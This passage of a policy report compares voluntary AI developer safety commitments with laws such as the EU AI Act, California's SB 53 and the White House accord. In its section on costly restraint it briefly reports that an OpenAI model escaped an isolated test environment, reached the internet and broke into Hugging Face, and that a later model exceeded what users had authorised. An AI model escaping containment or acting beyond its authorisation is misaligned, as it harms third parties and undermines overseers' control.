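Updates to these limits can also come later than planned. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical in any category. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached that level for cyber-attacks. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI had not broken a firm promise, since it had only said that it expected to make the update, but the model reached Critical before the revised framework was in place.

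### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a clause about rivals with weaker rules. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then make the change only if:

- It judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
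- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI presented the clause as a response to a changing industry, arguing that a careless release by another developer could increase the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Critics saw the clause as a way out of the company's commitments, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was one of the main complaints about the new framework.

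Exporters make the same argument about buyers who can go elsewhere, but it is only partly true for chatbots. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60. People who know about the rival can already use it, so they gain little if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards. But suppose another 1,000 people with bad intentions would only ever try ChatGPT, because they already have it on their phones. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped only 80 of every 100 requests, they would still be much stronger than the rival's, but the number of those people who get help would rise from 50 to 200, making the world more dangerous.

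The condition about overall risk ought to rule that out, but OpenAI decides whether its proposed change meets it. The requirement to remain stricter than the rival is firmer. Two companies that both followed such a rule could not keep undercutting each other, but a developer with no rules at all could still lead both to lower their standards towards its level.

Competitors' conduct can also influence a launch decision when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already created by other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to disclose how much weight it gave to that risk. The public acknowledgement that makes the clause fairly respectable is therefore required only when OpenAI formally changes the rules.

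The clause still appeared to be in force in September 2026, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the 2025 announcement that contains it. In May, OpenAI had confirmed in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy new laws, that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside the new one. But OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may change or disappear.

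Anthropic made a larger retreat in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. It no longer commits to pausing unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

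This argument has some merit, because a developer that stops loses revenue, talented staff and some of its influence over the rest of the industry. Admitting this openly is better than keeping a promise on paper that managers would abandon under pressure, because it warns legislators how little they can expect from a single company. But the race will often be closest when the models are most dangerous, and that is when the new policy requires least of Anthropic. The company also has to judge the size of its own lead.

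Leybold's charter made no exception for orders that a competitor would fill, but the company expected to earn back more than its refusals cost. Anthropic and OpenAI have rivals that could overtake them within months, and a developer that falls behind may not find other customers who value its caution enough to replace the lost revenue.

### Developers without safeguards

The companies these clauses refer to already exist. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and alter it outside the developer's control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

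If a closed developer keeps a dangerous capability from the public in January, an open-weight model could therefore offer something similar in May. The restriction still has value, because governments and DNA companies could use the four months to improve their defences. But it only delays the danger unless open-weight developers show the same restraint. The estimate describes models in general, and the delay in biology could be longer or shorter.

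Most of a closed developer's safeguards do not work on a published model. The developer cannot monitor conversations on someone else's computer or suspend a user. An exporter cannot recall a pump either, but each pump goes to one buyer, while anyone can copy a published model as often as they like. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by treating the release of weights as a significant change that may need a new assessment, with tests that allow for what outsiders might do to the model.

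A developer may have good reasons to publish its model's weights, such as letting researchers examine the model and small companies use it without depending on a supplier. It is still a free rider if other developers' restraint protects the whole industry's reputation and helps prevent strict laws. Nobody has measured for AI what Barnett and King measured for chemicals, but a frightened public might not distinguish much between chatbots.

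Biological design tools are a less visible gap. These models learn from DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design new molecules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, reports that only 3 per cent of 375 such tools had any safeguards. This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because many of the tools would be useless to a weapon-maker and need no safeguards. But developers of the risky tools still have weak incentives to add them. Many are university groups that earn their reputation by sharing their work, have few sales to protect and seldom have a compliance office.

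Terrorist groups already use every major chatbot, according to a study mentioned in The Decoder. If so, dangerous users do not always go to the least careful supplier, and the leading companies' own safeguards matter a good deal because some of the people they are meant to stop already use their chatbots.

### Costly restraint in 2026

Developers did give up things of value in 2026. In July an OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and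 promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

OpenAI acted because the model might have reached Critical, its highest cyber threshold, just as it had acted on a possible High rating in biology. It confirmed the Critical rating about three weeks later. Under the 2025 framework, it was supposed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

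The company also stopped one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If a company spent $5 billion a year on the computing it had to monitor, this would cost it another $1 billion a year.

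Then in September OpenAI called off the release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). That November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that this was slowing its releases.

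OpenAI's cancelled launch is the best evidence that developers will accept real losses without a specific legal order. The company earned nothing from a finished model it did not sell, and competitors were free to use the time. Its motive is less clear. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing scandal, as Leybold had, and another escape after the Hugging Face break-in might have cost it far more than cancelling the launch. OpenAI maintained that it was tightening its standards as its models improved and was not only reacting to the break-in.

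Most of this restraint also concerned cyber-attacks and models that exceed their instructions, not biological or chemical weapons. The two dangers give a company different incentives. A model that breaks into another company's computers creates an identifiable victim within days, and its developer may be liable. If a model gives someone useful advice about a pathogen, nothing may happen for years, and investigators may never connect the advice with an attack. A developer that withholds a model to protect its own security may be less willing to withhold one because of biological risks.

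Anthropic limited Fable 5 by passing biology questions to a weaker model, which gave many legitimate scientists a worse product than the one they were paying for. It also gave up sales of Mythos 5 by offering it only to vetted users. Anthropic has published no estimate of what these limits cost, but it could still sell a restricted version of the model widely, so it lost less than if it had withheld the model altogether.

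Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive from the US government, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card. Because the company was obeying an order, the suspension does not count as self-policing or belong among its voluntary delays.

In December 2026 OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on common thresholds and to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to the RBC-Ukraine news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. One stated aim was to keep careful companies from ending up worse off commercially. OpenAI cited its own September pause, which it said it had made despite losing ground to competitors.

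The DNA makers who wrote to Congress had the same complaint, but they wanted a law that would also bind the companies that refused to sign. An agreement among leading AI developers could spare them from choosing between caution and market share, if each could check what the others were doing. The agreement would not bind an open-weight developer that stayed outside, and the longer the members held back, the more customers that developer could win.

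## Laws for AI developers and the arguments over them

A law can bind developers that would refuse to join the agreement OpenAI proposed. By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had laws on the most capable AI models, while the federal government relied mainly on promises. Most of the state laws require developers to publish safety rules and follow them, but let each developer decide how strict its rules are. European law also requires developers to reduce the dangers they find.

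### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, among other duties, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to get round their safeguards, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

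A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. It lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that developers must assess, but lets each developer set the level of risk it will accept. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they obey the Act, while those that don't must show this in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers weapons. The first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers.

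The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

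So far the Commission has mostly asked companies questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

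Virkkunen called such requests the usual first step and said investigations could follow. Later that month, civil society groups were urging European leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The November questions concerned break-ins at other companies, so they give little idea of how strictly the Commission would judge safeguards against weapons-relevant help.

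### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. Catastrophic risks include a model helping someone create weapons. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which have 15 days to report an incident, according to BillTrack50.

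A large developer must "write, implement" and publish its framework, according to a CalMatters summary. The law therefore legally requires a company to follow a policy that it writes itself. The company can later weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A promise as vague as OpenAI's on outside tests would also be hard to enforce.

The legislature softened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. As a result, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident unless someone is injured or killed. Companies send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally.

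The Attorney General enforces the penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025), but it is small for companies of this size. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a week, and its developer could release it a week early by skipping a test it promised in its framework. A $1 million penalty would not deter the company even if detection were certain, although the bad publicity might.

California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as its milder successor.

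New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers of frontier models, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted while both were still bills. It requires them to publish their safety procedures and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, so New York's law, like California's, mostly requires disclosure.

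Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either by requiring safety audits, which can show whether a developer follows its own rules but do not strengthen weak ones.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a developer can do business in the state without an audit, but that having one may reduce its liability if its system causes harm. Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies.

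### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to have:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
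- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes any faults;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the team and receives the auditor's reports.

On paper, this is stricter than SB 53, which requires no outside auditor. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord's text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

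The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord may have some force anyway, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish companies that break public promises. The FTC is already investigating several AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. However, the risk of punishment gives a company a reason to promise little. The accord calls for "robust" controls, and the Cato Institute itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls qualify.

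The signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against. Nobody can say whether the accord has changed what any company does until those dates pass.

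An earlier federal measure also became milder before Trump signed it. In May 2026, a draft order proposed a 90-day government review of powerful models. PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing after industry objected, and that the final version, in June, cut the review to 30 days. The review is voluntary. Fortune (2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of" America's lead over China.

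Two of the accord's signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, also joined a French-led declaration in November. Its members promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### Congress and the states

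The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and would require internal risk management and outside evaluation. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

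Lawyers call it pre-emption when federal law overrides state law. A June draft by the same two representatives would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November Trahan instead proposed a "floor" that would let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The bill lapses in early January 2027, but the Democrats will then control both houses and could bring back Trahan's version.

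The Trump administration has also tried to restrain the states without a statute. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months later the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican-sponsored bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

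### Why AI companies ask for binding rules

On the day Newsom signed the two audit laws, OpenAI said it supported both and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because it feared California's rules would conflict with national and international standards.

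OpenAI may simply want its competitors to bear the same costs, as the DNA makers did. That fits its call for nationwide rules.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat" around them. If a compulsory audit cost every developer $10 million, it would take 0.02 per cent of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but 2 per cent from one earning $500 million. But many small rivals would avoid such costs, because the heaviest duties in California start at $500 million in revenue and the FRONTIER Act applies only to very large models. Ferguson's warning applies more strongly to a licensing system that covered every developer.

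A company might also want a mild federal law to prevent stricter state ones. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. It gave up little by supporting the 2026 California laws, since neither requires an audit. The wider technology industry openly wants a national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

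A company's response to Trahan's proposal can help show which motive it has. A company that only wants to bind its careless rivals can accept a federal floor, while one that wants to escape strict state laws will object to it. The test is imperfect, because a company may sincerely object to following several incompatible sets of rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the trade group's head, Matt Schruers, said at a December debate that such conflicts are especially costly for small businesses. A company can also have both motives, so the provisions it supports are a better guide than its general enthusiasm for regulation.

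### How AI models differ from pumps and DNA

The record on dual-use goods applies to AI only as far as the two trades are alike. A model that runs on its developer's computers is in several ways easier to control than a pump, but an open-weight model is harder to control.

Only a few companies make the most capable models, much as in the bulk DNA trade, so one law could cover most of them. But open-weight models catch up within months, which adds new suppliers. Rules based on revenue or computing power can also miss university groups' biological design tools, which need far less computing power than a chatbot. OpenAI's "capability-based" rules would in principle cover these tools, but officials would first have to test what each one can do, which is harder than checking a developer's revenue.

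Outsiders can test some of an AI developer's safeguards. An official could put a thousand dangerous questions to every public chatbot in a day, while a convincing false enquiry to a pump maker might take weeks of emails. Testing chatbots this way would show how well a model refuses, but not how the company handles suspicious users or what its unreleased models can do. Officials depend largely on the company's reports for that information, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing. An inspector could ask to see a developer's records of conversations, but reading them would intrude on ordinary users' privacy, which is a much smaller problem with a pump maker's order book.

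Harm is harder to trace to an AI developer than to a manufacturer. Inspectors could identify Leybold's welders, but they could not tell from a pathogen that its maker had taken advice from a chatbot. Police who seized an attacker's laptop might find the conversation, and the developer could then search its own records. If the attacker had run an open-weight model offline, the developer would have no record. This difficulty makes liability a weak deterrent and strengthens the case for requiring safeguards in advance.

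The two kinds of model differ most in whether they can be recalled. Anthropic could suspend access to two models on government orders in June 2026, but nobody can recall published weights. Legal controls on weights therefore have to apply before publication, as an export licence applies before shipment. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires official permission before a release, although the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

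AI models also cross borders without a physical shipment for customs officers to inspect. The June order shows that a government can still use export-control powers against a model, but enforcement relied on Anthropic's compliance. European dual-use law generally exempts software in the public domain, so a published model would probably be exempt even if lawmakers added model weights to the control list.

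Governments can inspect the advanced chips that developers use to train models, but their record is mixed. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had yet shipped. In November the department issued a rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply such chips to China. Chip controls can slow the training of a dangerous model but do much less to stop someone from using a finished one, because running a model takes far less computing than training it.

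### The case for a mandate

The simplest argument for a mandate is its reach. Even the Cato Institute, which broadly welcomes the White House accord, asks what would happen if a new developer appeared and ignored it. A law would bind that developer once it fell within the law's scope. Opponents reply that a law would still not cover foreign companies or anything below its thresholds. That is true, but a voluntary agreement doesn't cover them either, and it also leaves out any large domestic company that chooses not to sign.

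Supporters also say that a mandate spreads the cost of safety equally. Laws like SB 53 do this only in part, because each developer has to follow its own framework. A developer that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The argument better supports a common minimum, such as a set of tests that every developer's safeguards must pass.

A shared legal standard would also reduce antitrust risk. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over an alleged agreement to "pace" their work. Companies that obey the same law do not have to make agreements with their competitors.

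The need for verification may be the strongest reason for a law, because developers now decide how much outsiders can see. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, said that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Her law bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having a financial interest that would impair their judgement, and requires them to keep reports for at least ten years.

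Sceptics reply that audits often examine paperwork, which may be why certification achieved so little at American chemical plants. Under the accord, each company also chooses its auditor. The Cato Institute sees this as an advantage because it avoids government licensing, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A law could address much of this criticism by having independent testers try to get dangerous help from the model.

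### The case against a mandate

Critics say that AI changes too quickly for legislation. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and later, partly because technical standards were not ready. The duties on general-purpose models kept their dates, so such delays are not inevitable. The pace of change is also a reason to avoid locking in weak rules. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, objected to a three-year ban on state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Legislators can reduce the problem by writing the aim into law and letting an agency update the tests.

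Officials know less about the models than the people who build them, which is another objection to these laws. An agency that cannot recruit experts may accept whatever a developer tells it. But government inspectors found many security gaps at American chemical plants, even though the owners knew the sites better than the inspectors did. A law can also require outside experts, as Virkkunen says the AI Act does.

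The Cato Institute is more worried about officials having too much discretion. The accord does not define when the government may intervene or what penalties it may impose, so the institute fears that an administration could punish companies it dislikes. A statute with defined duties and a right of appeal would address that concern better than the accord. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes the legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau as saying that voluntary pledges never work without regulators to follow them up. "Never" is too strong, since Responsible Care may have made chemical plants safer.

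Foreign competition is a more serious objection. If the United States slows its own developers, Chinese ones may overtake them and follow weaker rules. The risk depends on the length of the delay. A 30-day review before release would use up about a quarter of the roughly four-month lead that closed models have over open-weight ones, and the rejected 90-day version would use up about three-quarters. A developer could also keep working on its next model during the review, which would reduce the loss.

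A large market can impose its rules on foreign companies that want to sell there. The AI Act already binds the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. But a developer that gives its model away and has no European customers would lose little from a European Commission ban. Agreement between governments would help. In September 2026, Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries called for shared standards and ways to verify them. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that neither the United States nor China took part.

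Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. A government can require developers on its territory to test a model before publishing it, including with the safeguards removed, and can forbid publication if the results are bad enough. It cannot do this to developers in countries that refuse to cooperate, whose models its citizens can still download in minutes. Opponents conclude that a mandate would burden only careful developers. But some people who want dangerous help will use whichever chatbot they already have rather than look for an unrestricted one. For those determined enough to look, it may be better to intervene when they try to buy DNA or equipment, where a legal duty to check customers applies whichever model they used.
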